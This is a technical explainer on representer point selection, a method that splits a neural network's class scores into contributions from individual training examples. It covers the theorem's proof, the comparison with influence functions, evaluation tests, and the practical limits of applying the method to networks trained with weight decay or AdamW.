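# Representer point selection: explaining a neural network's output as a sum over its training examples

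## Background: tracing a prediction back to training examples

Representer point selection is a method for explaining a neural network's prediction in terms of its training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and tested it mostly on image classifiers. The method writes a network's score for a class as a sum with one term per training example. Positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph of an antelope "deer" can therefore look up the training photographs with the largest positive and negative terms.

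Representer point selection is a form of training data attribution, which *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes as tracing a model's prediction back to its training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) that large training sets contain wrong labels, unrepresentative samples and sometimes examples planted by an attacker. A developer who sees a bad prediction would like to know which of these caused it. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) splits an attribution question into the behaviour to explain, the training entities that receive credit, and the measure of influence. For representer point selection, the behaviour is a single class score, the entities are individual training examples, and the measure is each example's share of the score.

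*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes similar examples, the training samples closest to the input, from influential instances, the training samples with the greatest impact on the trained model. A sample close to the input may have had almost no effect on the model's parameters, so attribution requires more than finding similar examples. Representer point selection uses both kinds of information, since each term in its sum multiplies a training example's similarity to the input by a weight for that example.

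### The parts of a classifier

Most neural classifiers consist of a feature extractor followed by one linear layer. The extractor, which may be dozens of layers deep, turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the feature vector. The linear layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W, which has one row per class, to give z = Wφ(x). Each entry of z is a logit, the score of one class before any further processing. Yeh and colleagues call this a "pre-activation".

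For example, suppose there are three classes, horse, dog and car, and a photograph has φ(x) = (2, 1). If the rows of W are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the logits are 3, 2 and −1.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Here it gives about 0.72 for horse, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for car.

During training, a loss function measures how badly these probabilities fit the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits gives the rate at which the loss changes as each logit increases. For cross-entropy, the gradient's entry is the probability minus 1 for the labelled class and the probability itself for every other class. Large entries, positive or negative, mean that the network fits the example badly.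 If the label is "horse", the gradient is (−0.28, 0.27, 0.01), so raising the horse logit would lower the loss. If someone had mislabelled the photograph "car", the gradient would be (0.72, 0.27, −0.99).

L2 regularization adds a penalty λ||W||² to the training objective, where ||W||² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. The squared weights in the matrix above sum to 5, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.05. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight stays away from zero only as far as the loss on the training data pulls it the other way.

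A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty, is zero. For example, if a single weight w has loss (w − 3)² and penalty 0.5w², the gradient is 2(w − 3) + w, which is zero at w = 2. The loss alone is smallest at w = 3, and the penalty moves the solution closer to zero. A stationary point is not necessarily the best solution, or even a minimum. The function w³ has zero gradient at w = 0, but its value is lower at every negative w.

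### Kernels and the classical representer theorem

The idea of writing a prediction as a sum over training examples predates deep learning and comes from the theory of kernels. A kernel k(x, x′) is a similarity function that equals an inner product of feature vectors, φ(x)·φ(x′), for some choice of φ. For inputs with two coordinates, the kernel (x·x′)² corresponds to φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). Users can compute a kernel without writing out the feature vectors, which have infinitely many entries for many popular kernels.

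Each kernel k has an associated space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains the weighted sums of functions k(·, x′) and the limits of those sums, and each function f in it has a size ||f||. The value f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x), so mathematicians call k(·, x) the "representer of evaluation" at x.

Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, considered a learner that picks from this space a function minimizing

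C(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + g(||f||).

The cost C may be almost anything, provided it depends on f only through the outputs at the n training inputs (the labels are part of C). The penalty g must be strictly increasing. Under these assumptions every minimizer has the form

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ).

This reduces a problem that may have infinitely many dimensions to finding n numbers. Kimeldorf and Wahba had proved the case of squared error with a quadratic penalty by 1971. Schölkopf and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary loss functions and any strictly increasing penalty.

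Their proof splits any candidate f into a part built from the training terms k(·, xᵢ) and a remainder v orthogonal to all of them. The output at a training input is the inner product of f with one of those terms, so v affects neither that output nor the loss C. But a nonzero v increases the size of f, and hence the penalty, so a minimizer must have v = 0.

The penalty is essential. Without it, a learner could add any v and keep the same training loss, because v leaves every training output unchanged. Adding v would still change predictions on new inputs, and we could not attribute that change to any training example. If g is nondecreasing but not strictly increasing, some minimizer still has the required form, but others may not.

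Yeh and colleagues name two ways in which a deep network fails the theorem's assumptions. First, the theorem covers functions in the space of a fixed kernel, but a network learns its features from the same data it later classifies, so its similarity function changes during training. Second, the theorem describes a global minimizer, which is difficult if not impossible to find for a deep network. In practice, training ends near a stationary point at best. The theorem is also of limited use for explanations because, with C so general, it guarantees that coefficients α₁, …, αₙ exist but gives no formula for them. Yeh and colleagues avoided all three problems by treating only the last linear layer, with an L2 penalty on W.

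### Influence functions

The main alternative is to estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training example were missing. Koh and Liang (2017) took this approach in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Leave-one-out retraining measures the change directly by training the model again without the example and comparing the predictions. Doing this for a whole training set of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, so Koh and Liang adapted an approximation from robust statistics.

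Write Lᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i when the model has parameters θ, with any penalty folded in, and Lₜ(θ) for the loss on the test input. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at θ̂. Now give example i a small extra weight ε. At the old parameters the gradient of the new objective is ε∇Lᵢ(θ̂), because the rest was already zero. To restore a zero gradient, the parameters must shift by a step Δ with HΔ ≈ −ε∇Lᵢ(θ̂), which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ̂). The chain rule turns this shift into a change in the test loss, and the rate of change per unit of added weight is the influence function:

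influence of i on the test loss = −∇Lₜ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ̂).

Removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is (1/n)∇Lₜ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ̂). A positive value means the example helped lower the test loss.

The inverse Hessian converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters barely shift where the training loss curves steeply, because even a small move would greatly increase the loss on the other examples. The same push moves them much further where the loss is nearly flat. With a single parameter, reducing the curvature from 10 to 0.1 makes the shift a hundred times larger.

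Koh and Liang showed why this factor matters with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images is never negative either. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. With H⁻¹ included, many images with the same label turned out to be harmful. A score built from plain inner products cannot identify these images, which matters when the kernel is an inner product of non-negative features.

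The derivation of the estimate assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that the parameters are at its minimum. For logistic regression on ten handwritten digits, which meets those conditions, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes after retraining. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This was an easier test than full retraining, because after removing an example they resumed training from the finished parameters instead of starting afresh. Hammoudeh and Lowd list this difference in starting point among the main sources of error on deep networks, along with the failure to reach a stationary point. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of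 reweighting or filtering data.

The approximation seems to be at fault more than the counterfactual itself. MAGIC computes the exact influence function by differentiating through the entire training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that this predicts the effects of data changes almost perfectly, but requires a separate backward pass through all of training for each prediction. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) used TracIn, which takes less computation and needs no Hessian. It sums, over checkpoints saved during training, the learning rate times the inner product of the training and test loss gradients.

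### Shares and removals

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, group influence functions, representer points and TracIn as methods for finding which training examples influenced a prediction. However, the first two measure different kinds of influence. Representer point selection divides an existing score into shares, one for each training example, while influence functions estimate what the score would have been if an example had been absent from training. Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison of methods accordingly lists influence functions, but not representer points, as estimators of the leave-one-out effect.

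Suppose a training set contains the same photograph twice, with the same label. Dividing the score among the training examples gives both copies equal shares, which may be large. Yet deleting one copy is likely to change very little, because the other remains, as Garima and colleagues observe in criticizing the leave-one-out standard. Shares also add up to the score by construction, while removal effects need not. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that removing a whole group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of the individual effects. Neither quantity is the "true" influence, and the two can differ for the same example even in a linear model.

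The sign of a training example's influence also depends on what is being explained. Yeh and colleagues explain the score of a chosen class, and call training examples excitatory if their representer values for that class are positive and inhibitory if they are negative. Garima and colleagues explain the loss on the test input, and call examples that reduce it proponents and examples that increase it opponents. Excitatory examples for the predicted class correspond to proponents when the prediction is correct and to opponents when it is wrong, because raising the score of the wrong class increases the loss.

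### Two common tests

No one knows the correct attribution for a deep network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. One common test is whether a method helps find mislabelled examples. The experimenter corrupts some labels, trains a model on the result, ranks the training examples by importance, and counts how many corrupted labels appear near the top. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, then ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking them in order of training loss or in random order. For representer points, examples are ranked by the size of the coefficient for their own label.

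This test is easy to run and has an obvious use, but it is only loosely related to explanation. It requires no test input. Mislabelled examples also tend to have large losses, so a method can do well by tracking the loss even if it is wrong about individual predictions.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, preferred the deletion test because it corresponds more directly to the idea of data influence. For a given test input, the experimenter removes the k training examples with the highest positive influence, retrains, and records the change in the model's output for the true class. If the ranking is good, this output falls, and removing the k examples with the most negative influence should make it rise. Because two training runs on the same data can give different models, the experimenter averages the change over several retrainings.

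Repeating this for several values of k gives a curve, whose average height is the area-under-curve score, AUC-DEL. If deleting the 10, 20 and 30 examples with the most positive influence changes the output by −0.02, −0.05 and −0.08, their score, AUC-DEL₊, is −0.05. AUC-DEL₋ is the corresponding score for examples with negative influence. A good method has a strongly negative AUC-DEL₊ and a strongly positive AUC-DEL₋.

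Testing one method and one sign on fifty test inputs, with five values of k and ten retrainings for each combination, takes 2,500 training runs. Because the test measures the effect of removing examples, a poor result for a method that divides up a score is ambiguous. The shares may be wrong, or they may be correct but not predict what happens when examples are removed.

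## The last-layer theorem and its coefficients

Yeh and colleagues consider a network with logits z = Wφ(x) and the training objective

(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ||W||²,

where Lᵢ is the loss on training example i and λ is greater than zero. The penalty covers only W. The feature extractor can have any depth, and may even return the input unchanged. Their Theorem 3.1 states that if the parameters are a stationary point of this objective, the logit of class j for any input x is

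zⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), with αᵢⱼ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is the logit of class j for training example i. The coefficient αᵢⱼ, called the global importance, is the same for every input x, while the inner product φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), called the local importance, depends on x. Their product is the representer value of example i, which is the amount it contributes to the class j logit for x.

### The proof

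At a stationary point the gradient of the objective in W is zero. The penalty contributes 2λW to this gradient, so

(1/n) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂W + 2λW = 0.

Since λ is not zero, we can solve for W:

W = −(1/(2λn)) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂W.

Next comes the chain rule. The weight Wⱼₖ affects the loss on example i only through logit j, where it multiplies the feature φₖ(xᵢ). Hence ∂Lᵢ/∂Wⱼₖ = (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢⱼ) φₖ(xᵢ), and row j of W is

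Wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ φ(xᵢ).

Taking the inner product of both sides with φ(x) gives zⱼ on the left and the theorem's sum on the right.

As in the classical theorem, each row Wⱼ of the weight matrix is a weighted sum of training feature vectors, with no component orthogonal to all of them.

A model with a single weight w and two training examples illustrates the formula. Let the features be 1 and 2, the targets 0 and 6, the loss half the squared error, and λ = 0.25. The objective is smallest at w = 2, where the model outputs 2 and 4. Here 2λn = 1, so each coefficient is the target minus the output, which is −2 for the first example and 2 for the second. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature and adding the results gives the weight, −2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 2. For a new input with feature 3, the output is 6. The first example contributes −6 and the second contributes 12.

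The theorem is stated for a stationary point of the whole network, but the proof uses only the gradient with respect to W, so the parameters inside φ can take any values. This matters because a deep network may have no useful stationary point. Some weights are scale-invariant, which means that multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the network's output unchanged. If the objective penalizes those weights, shrinking them always lowers the penalty without changing the loss, so the gradient cannot be zero unless the weights are. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves a result of this kind. The last-layer theorem can still apply to such a network, because the gradient with respect to W can be zero even when the gradient with respect to the other parameters is not.

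The theorem holds at any stationary point of the full objective, including a saddle point or a poor local minimum. Two such points can have different W only if their φ differs, because for a fixed φ, cross-entropy is convex in W and the penalty is strictly convex, so only one W is stationary. The theorem also holds for any φ, including random features, so an exact sum is not evidence that the features are good.

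The formula for the coefficients is older than its use on neural networks. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2004), in *Some Properties of Regularized Kernel Methods*, proved it for kernel methods with any convex loss, and credited earlier work by Girosi and Wahba for the case of differentiable losses. Their coefficients are also derivatives of the loss, with the same factor of −1/(2λn). The constant depends on how the objective is written; Hammoudeh and Lowd use a penalty with λ/2 in place of λ, which gives 1/(λn). Using the wrong convention doesn't change the ranking of training examples, but it makes their shares add up to twice or half the logit.

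### Coefficients for softmax cross-entropy

Write pᵢⱼ for the probability that the network gives class j on training example i, and let yᵢⱼ be 1 if j is the example's label and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy gradient is then pᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ, so the coefficient is

αᵢⱼ = (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)/(2λn).

The softmax function never returns exactly 0 or 1, so an example's coefficient is positive for its own label and negative for every other class. No coefficient can exceed 1/(2λn) in size. Yeh and colleagues describe the coefficient as the example's "resistance" to shrinking the weights, and this resistance is small when the network already fits the example well.

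Suppose λ = 0.001 and the network is trained on CIFAR-10, whose training set has n = 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Then 2λn = 100, and no coefficient can exceed 0.01. If the network gives a training image's label probability 0.9, the image's coefficient for that label is (1 − 0.9)/100 = 0.001. If it gives the label only 0.02, perhaps because someone mislabelled the image, the coefficient is 0.0098. When both images are equally similar to the test image, the second contributes almost ten times as much as the first. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the many well-fitted images can together still supply most of a logit.

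If the network fitted every example perfectly, every coefficient would be zero, and so would the last-layer weights W. But a network with W = 0 gives all classes equal probability, which is not a perfect fit. A penalized network at a stationary point must therefore leave some error on its training data, and W is a sum of the training examples' features, each weighted in proportion to the error on that example.

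An example's coefficients sum to zero over the classes, because the labels yᵢⱼ and the probabilities pᵢⱼ both sum to 1. The rows of W therefore also sum to zero, and so do the logits of every input. The three-class matrix used earlier, with rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1), cannot be stationary because its rows do not sum to zero. Subtracting the average row from each row would lower the penalty without changing any probabilities. Users can check a network by summing its logits (without any bias) for an input. If the sum is not zero, the theorem does not apply to the network's weights as they stand, though a sum of zero does not prove that it applies.

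In a search for mislabelled data, ranking examples by the coefficient for their own label gives the same order as ranking them by their loss under the same model. The coefficient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label, and the loss is −log p, so both fall as p rises. One conference reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper asked whether more influential examples are more likely to be mislabelled, since the most positive examples in the paper's figures seemed to have correct labels. A large coefficient does indicate that the model fits an example poorly, but the model can fit a rare or difficult photograph with the right label just as poorly.

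### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

A representer value can be positive (excitatory) or negative (inhibitory), and its magnitude is large only if the coefficient and the similarity are both large. With the numbers above, the poorly fitted image contributes 2.94 to its class's logit when its similarity to the input is 300, but only 0.098 when the similarity is 10. The well-fitted image contributes 0.3 at a similarity of 300, which is more than the poorly fitted image contributes at 10.

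Similarity here is an inner product, so it depends on the lengths of the feature vectors as well as their directions. An input is therefore not always most similar to itself. For example, the vector (2, 1) has an inner product of 5 with itself and 10 with (4, 2). Training examples with long feature vectors can also receive large shares for many different inputs.

Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the last layer. All features are then non-negative, and so are all similarities, so each representer value has the same sign as its coefficient, and that sign depends only on the training example's label. Every training image labelled "horse" is excitatory for "horse" and every other training image is inhibitory, whatever the input. Koh and Liang found the same pattern when they left the inverse Hessian out of influence functions. Because the label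 determines the sign, only the size of the value can distinguish one dog from another as evidence against "horse".

If example i does not belong to class j, its coefficient is −pᵢⱼ/(2λn). So the strongest inhibitory examples for "horse" are training images that resemble the input and have another label, but to which the network still assigns a high probability of "horse".

Yeh and colleagues looked at such images in Animals with Attributes, a dataset of animal photographs. For a picture of three grizzly bears, the three most excitatory images were similar-looking grizzlies. For a rhino, the inhibitory images included elephants and zebras. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for "antelope". Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant,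 and was labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear with larger objects. They suggested allowing several labels per image or removing the confusing photographs.

This diagnosis is plausible, and the labels are a real defect in the data, but the 12 cases are not independent evidence. A training image has the same coefficient for every input, and antelope photographs probably have similar features, so the same images are likely to recur. The animal results also came from a last layer refitted to the original network's probabilities instead of the labels. The coefficient is then a difference between two probabilities, and an image is strongly inhibitory when the refitted layer gives it a much higher probability of "antelope" than the original network did.

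Another reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper doubted that such images explain a prediction at all. The method returns a photograph and a number, and the viewer has to notice the unlabelled antelope and work out the explanation. The reviewer found the method more convincing as a tool for debugging datasets, and the antelope case fits that use well.

### An identity, not a training method

The coefficients depend on the probabilities pᵢⱼ, which depend on W, so we have to find W before we can use the theorem to rewrite it in terms of the training data. In the small example above, we needed w = 2 to compute the coefficients −2 and 2. *An algebraic characterization of the optimum of regularized kernel methods* (Dinuzzo and De Nicolao, 2009) showed that for any convex loss the coefficients satisfy a system of fixed-point equations, in which the unknowns appear on both sides.

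Squared error is an exception, because its gradient is linear in the output and the equations have a direct solution. Camporeale (2025), in *PARIS*, used this to select training data for predicting geomagnetic storms. With an objective of half the summed squared errors plus (λ/2)||w||², the coefficients are

α = (ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y,

where the rows of Φ are the training feature vectors, y holds the targets and I is the identity matrix. Rearranging gives α = (y − Φw)/λ, the training errors divided by λ, as the general formula requires. (The paper's pseudocode instead sets α = Φw, which is the vector of predictions and conflicts with its own solution.)

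Other coefficients can produce the same network. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) shows that one can add to the coefficients any vector that the matrix of training similarities maps to zero, without changing the output on any input. There are usually many such vectors. With 50,000 training examples and 512 features, the similarity matrix has rank at most 512, so each class's coefficients can change in at least 49,488 independent directions. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, one could add the first copy's coefficient to the second's and set the first to zero.

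The theorem sets each training example's coefficient equal to the derivative of the loss on that example. This choice is sensible because it treats identical examples identically and ties each coefficient to how well the network fits that example. But other coefficients could also make the shares sum to the logit.

### The bias term

Most last layers compute z = Wφ(x) + b, where the bias b adds a constant to each logit. The theorem omits the bias, but there are two common ways to include it.

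One way to handle the bias is to append a constant 1 to every feature vector. The bias becomes an extra column of W, and the penalty applies to it like any other weight. The theorem then holds exactly, with the similarity φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) + 1. Each training example contributes an additional αᵢⱼ to the logit of class j for every input, and these contributions add up to bⱼ.

The other option is to leave the bias unpenalized and outside the sum. The shares then add up to zⱼ − bⱼ, so bⱼ is not attributed to any training example. Setting the gradient in bⱼ to zero also makes the coefficients for class j sum to zero over the training examples, a condition De Vito and colleagues derived for kernel methods. For cross-entropy, this means that the average predicted probability of "horse" on the training set equals the fraction of training images labelled "horse".

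When the bias carries no penalty, the coefficients sum to zero, so whether an example counts as excitatory or inhibitory can depend on where one places the origin of the feature space. Let μ be any fixed vector, such as the average training feature vector. Because the coefficients sum to zero, subtracting μ from every φ(xᵢ) does not change Wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼφ(xᵢ). We can also subtract μ from φ(x) and change the bias to compensate. The logits, weights and coefficients stay the same, and both decompositions are exact, but the similarities become (φ(xᵢ) − μ)·(φ(x) − μ), and some of them may be negative. A training image labelled "dog" can then be excitatory for "horse".

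Camporeale uses the first approach in the main derivation, but estimates λ with a variant of the second, keeping the trained bias fixed and subtracting it from the targets. Comparing representer values across implementations therefore requires checking which approach each one uses.

### When the gradient is not zero

In practice the gradient in W is never exactly zero. Let G be the gradient of the full objective in W at the weights that training actually produced. Repeating the proof with G on the right-hand side instead of zero gives

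Wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ φ(xᵢ) + Gⱼ/(2λ).

The sum of the representer values therefore differs from the logit by Gⱼ·φ(x)/(2λ), so a smaller λ makes the error larger. With λ = 0.001, dividing by 2λ multiplies the leftover gradient by 500. If Gⱼ·φ(x) is 0.002, the sum is off by 1, which is as large as the gap between the horse and dog logits in the earlier example.

The one-weight model shows how quickly the error grows, even with a large λ. Suppose training stops at w = 1.8, 10% short of 2. The outputs are 1.8 and 3.6, so the coefficients become −1.8 and 2.4, and the weight rebuilt from them is −1.8 × 1 + 2.4 × 2 = 3. For the input with feature 3, the model outputs 5.4, but the shares add up to 9, which is 67% more than the output.

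Hammoudeh and Lowd write that final layers have rarely reached a stationary point when training ends, and they expect poor estimates without further fine-tuning. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the size of the gradient over the full training set fell during training on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for GPT-2, and it rose on the large image dataset ImageNet, although the networks were still improving. These measurements cover all parameters, so the last layer may be closer to stationary than they suggest.

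A more basic difficulty is that the network may have been trained without an L2 penalty. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, point out that adding one afterwards violates the stationarity assumption. If the gradient of the loss alone is zero, the gradient of the new objective is G = 2λW, so the error term G/(2λ) equals W and the representer values sum to zero for every input.

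Yeh and colleagues note that L2 weight decay is common practice, but a network trained with weight decay does not necessarily meet the condition. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, by an amount that depends on a setting δ. Whether this amounts to an L2 penalty depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. In *Cautious Weight Decay*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show that it does for plain stochastic gradient descent, with λ = δ/2. Weight decay does not generally amount to an L2 penalty for AdamW, which *On the O(√d/K^¼) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ₁ Norm* (2025) describes as the dominant optimizer for deep networks.

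*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that if AdamW converges when using the full training set at each step, it instead reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the unpenalized loss, subject to no weight exceeding 1/δ in size. With a typical δ of 0.01, the limit is 100, and the 2025 paper on AdamW's convergence found that weights stayed within it in practice. If no weight reaches the limit, the first-order conditions require the gradient of the unpenalized loss to be zero, which is the case in which the representer values sum to zero.

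*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) partly justifies applying the theorem to networks trained with AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant ε. When δ times each weight is much smaller than 1, AdamW comes to rest at approximately stationary points of an L2-penalized loss with λ = εδ/2, so the theorem applies in principle. However, ε is commonly 10⁻⁸, so with δ = 0.01 the effective λ is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the formula would multiply any leftover gradient by ten billion. For most modern networks, one therefore has to refit the last layer with an explicit penalty rather than use the weights as trained.

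### Hidden layers

The proof does not require W to be the last layer. Yeh and colleagues note that the theorem applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix before an activation function. For a hidden layer, φ(x) is the vector of activations entering that layer, and the decomposition explains each unit's pre-activation, the number passed to the ReLU.

A hidden unit has no label, so the refit needs a different target and a different loss. Yeh and colleagues use the unit's activation in the given network. If z is the new pre-activation and a is the given activation, their loss for one unit is

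½ max(z, 0)·z − a·z.

This loss is convex, and at its minimum the new activation max(z, 0) equals a. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is max(z, 0) − a, so the coefficient of a training example is (a − max(z, 0))/(2λn). The coefficients for softmax and squared error follow the same pattern, with the target probability minus the predicted probability for softmax and the target minus the output for squared error.

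The shares add up to the hidden unit's pre-activation, but they do not give each training example's share of the logits. If two training examples contribute 4 and −5 to a unit's pre-activation, the total is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. Applying the ReLU to each share separately would give 4 and 0, which do not add up to that output. Attributing a logit through a hidden layer would require a rule for dividing each ReLU's output among the training examples, and the theorem does not include one.

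## Applying the method to a trained network: procedure, cost and first results

Most trained networks are not at a stationary point of an L2-penalized objective, so the theorem does not hold for their weights. Yeh and colleagues therefore replace the last layer. They keep the feature extractor, fit a new W with an explicit penalty, and decompose the logits of the resulting network, called the surrogate.

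A developer who can still choose the model can fit the new layer to the labels and use the surrogate in place of the original network. This does not help someone who has to explain a network already in use, because the refitted layer may make different predictions. For that case, Yeh and colleagues fit the new layer to the given network's outputs instead of the labels.

### The procedure

For a given network with a softmax output, the steps are:

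1. Run every training example through the network once. Store its feature vector φ(xᵢ) and the probability qᵢⱼ that the network gives to each class j.
2. Starting from the given weights, look for the W that minimizes the average cross-entropy between the stored probabilities and the new layer's probabilities pᵢⱼ, plus λ||W||².
3. Continue until the gradient is very close to zero.
4. Compute the coefficients αᵢⱼ = (qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)/(2λn).
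5. To explain the score of class j for an input x, compute φ(x), multiply each inner product φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) by αᵢⱼ, and sort the training examples by the result.

Only the last step depends on x. With 50,000 training images, 512 features and ten classes, the stored numbers take up about 100 megabytes. Each explanation needs about 26 million multiplications, which a modern processor completes in a fraction of a second.

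The third step needs more precision than ordinary training provides, because ordinary training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples and so keeps moving around the solution. Yeh and colleagues finish with gradient descent using a line search, which tries several step lengths and accepts one that lowers the objective, or with L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature. Both use the gradient over the whole training set, which takes little compute when only W changes and the feature vectors are already in memory. The problem is convex and has a single solution for a given λ, so the starting point affects only the running time. Users can check the result by adding up the representer values for a few inputs and comparing each sum with the surrogate's logit.

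### Suitable losses

The second step requires a loss that measures how much the new layer's output differs from the given network's. Yeh and colleagues call a convex loss "suitable" to an activation function if minimizing it with no penalty makes the two outputs equal after the activation.

For softmax, the loss is the cross-entropy −Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ. Its derivative with respect to logit j is pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ, which is zero for every class only when the two sets of probabilities agree. For a hidden ReLU unit, the loss is the one given earlier. Minimizing it reproduces the given activation, but when that activation is zero, any pre-activation at or below zero minimizes the loss. A training example therefore has a coefficient of zero if the unit is off for that example in both networks.

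Suitability concerns the output after the activation, and the values before it may differ. Softmax probabilities do not change if we add the same number to every logit, and the logits of a penalized layer sum to zero. In the earlier example, the given network has logits of 3, 2 and −1 for horse, dog and car. A surrogate that matched its probabilities exactly would have logits of about 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33, so the representer values for "horse" would add up to 1.67 instead of 3. The method therefore divides each logit's difference from the average logit among the training examples, and only these differences affect the prediction.

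The definition also allows other losses. For example, half the squared difference between the two networks' logits is convex and meets the condition, but its coefficients would be differences between logits, divided by 2λn. The ranking of training examples can therefore depend on which suitable loss the user picks, even with the same features and the same λ.

### What the coefficients measure

When the targets were labels, the coefficient (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)/(2λn) measured the model's error on the training example. With qᵢⱼ in place of yᵢⱼ, it measures how far the surrogate's output differs from the given network's on that example, whether or not either is correct.

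The one-weight model from the previous section shows how much this matters. Its two training examples have features 1 and 2 and targets 0 and 6. Trained without a penalty, the model would have a weight of 2.4 and outputs of 2.4 and 4.8. Take this as the given network, and refit it to its own outputs with λ = 0.25. The new weight is 2, the same as when we fitted the penalized model to the targets. The coefficients were −2 and 2 then, but now they are 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 and 4.8 − 4 = 0.8. For a new input with feature 3, both versions output 6, which they split as follows:

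| Refitted to | First example | Second example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | −6 | 12 | 6 |
| Given network's outputs | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6 |

The first example changes from inhibitory to excitatory, although the surrogate is the same function in both cases. When the surrogate is fitted to the targets, the example's coefficient is negative because the output of 2 is above its target of 0. When the surrogate is fitted to the given network, the coefficient is positive because the penalty lowered the output from 2.4 to 2.

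The differences q − p exist only because of the penalty. Without it, the given weights would already be a solution and every difference would be zero. Reducing λ shrinks the differences, but it also shrinks the number that divides them, so the coefficients need not approach zero. At λ = 0.0025, the coefficients in this example are still 0.48 and 0.96.

For a classifier, the penalty usually makes the surrogate less confident than the given network, so a training image tends to have a positive coefficient for the class that the given network favours. If the surrogate is more confident about that image, the sign reverses. When the targets were labels, the image's label determined the sign, but it no longer does.

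This also affects the search for wrong labels. Suppose someone labelled a photograph of a horse "car", and 2λn = 100. If the given network did not learn the label and gives "car" a probability of 0.02, and the surrogate gives it 0.03, the image's coefficient for "car" is −0.0001. If the layer were fitted to the labels and also gave "car" 0.03, the coefficient would be 0.0097, close to the maximum. Fitting the layer to the labels is therefore better for finding mislabelled data.

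### How closely the surrogate matches

Yeh and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights. They refitted the last layer with λ = 0.001, which took less than a minute. They then added up the representer values and applied the softmax. The resulting probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's actual probabilities on both training and test images.

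The paper's formula for the actual output lacks the subscript "given" that marks the original network elsewhere. If the formula refers to the surrogate's output, the result confirms that the optimizer got close enough to a stationary point for the theorem to hold. If it refers to the original network's output, the result also shows that the surrogate makes nearly the same predictions as the original.

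Even on the second reading, a correlation between probabilities is a weak test of agreement between logits. Most points lie near 0 or 1, where very different logits give almost the same probability. Suppose the given network always assigns 0.999 to its preferred class and divides the rest equally among the other nine, while the surrogate assigns 0.99 and does the same. The correlation is then exactly 1, and the difference is too small to see on a plot. But the preferred logit exceeds the others by 9.1 in the given network and by only 6.8 in the surrogate. For a user who cares about the size of the representer values, a better test is to compare the logits directly, after subtracting each network's average logit.

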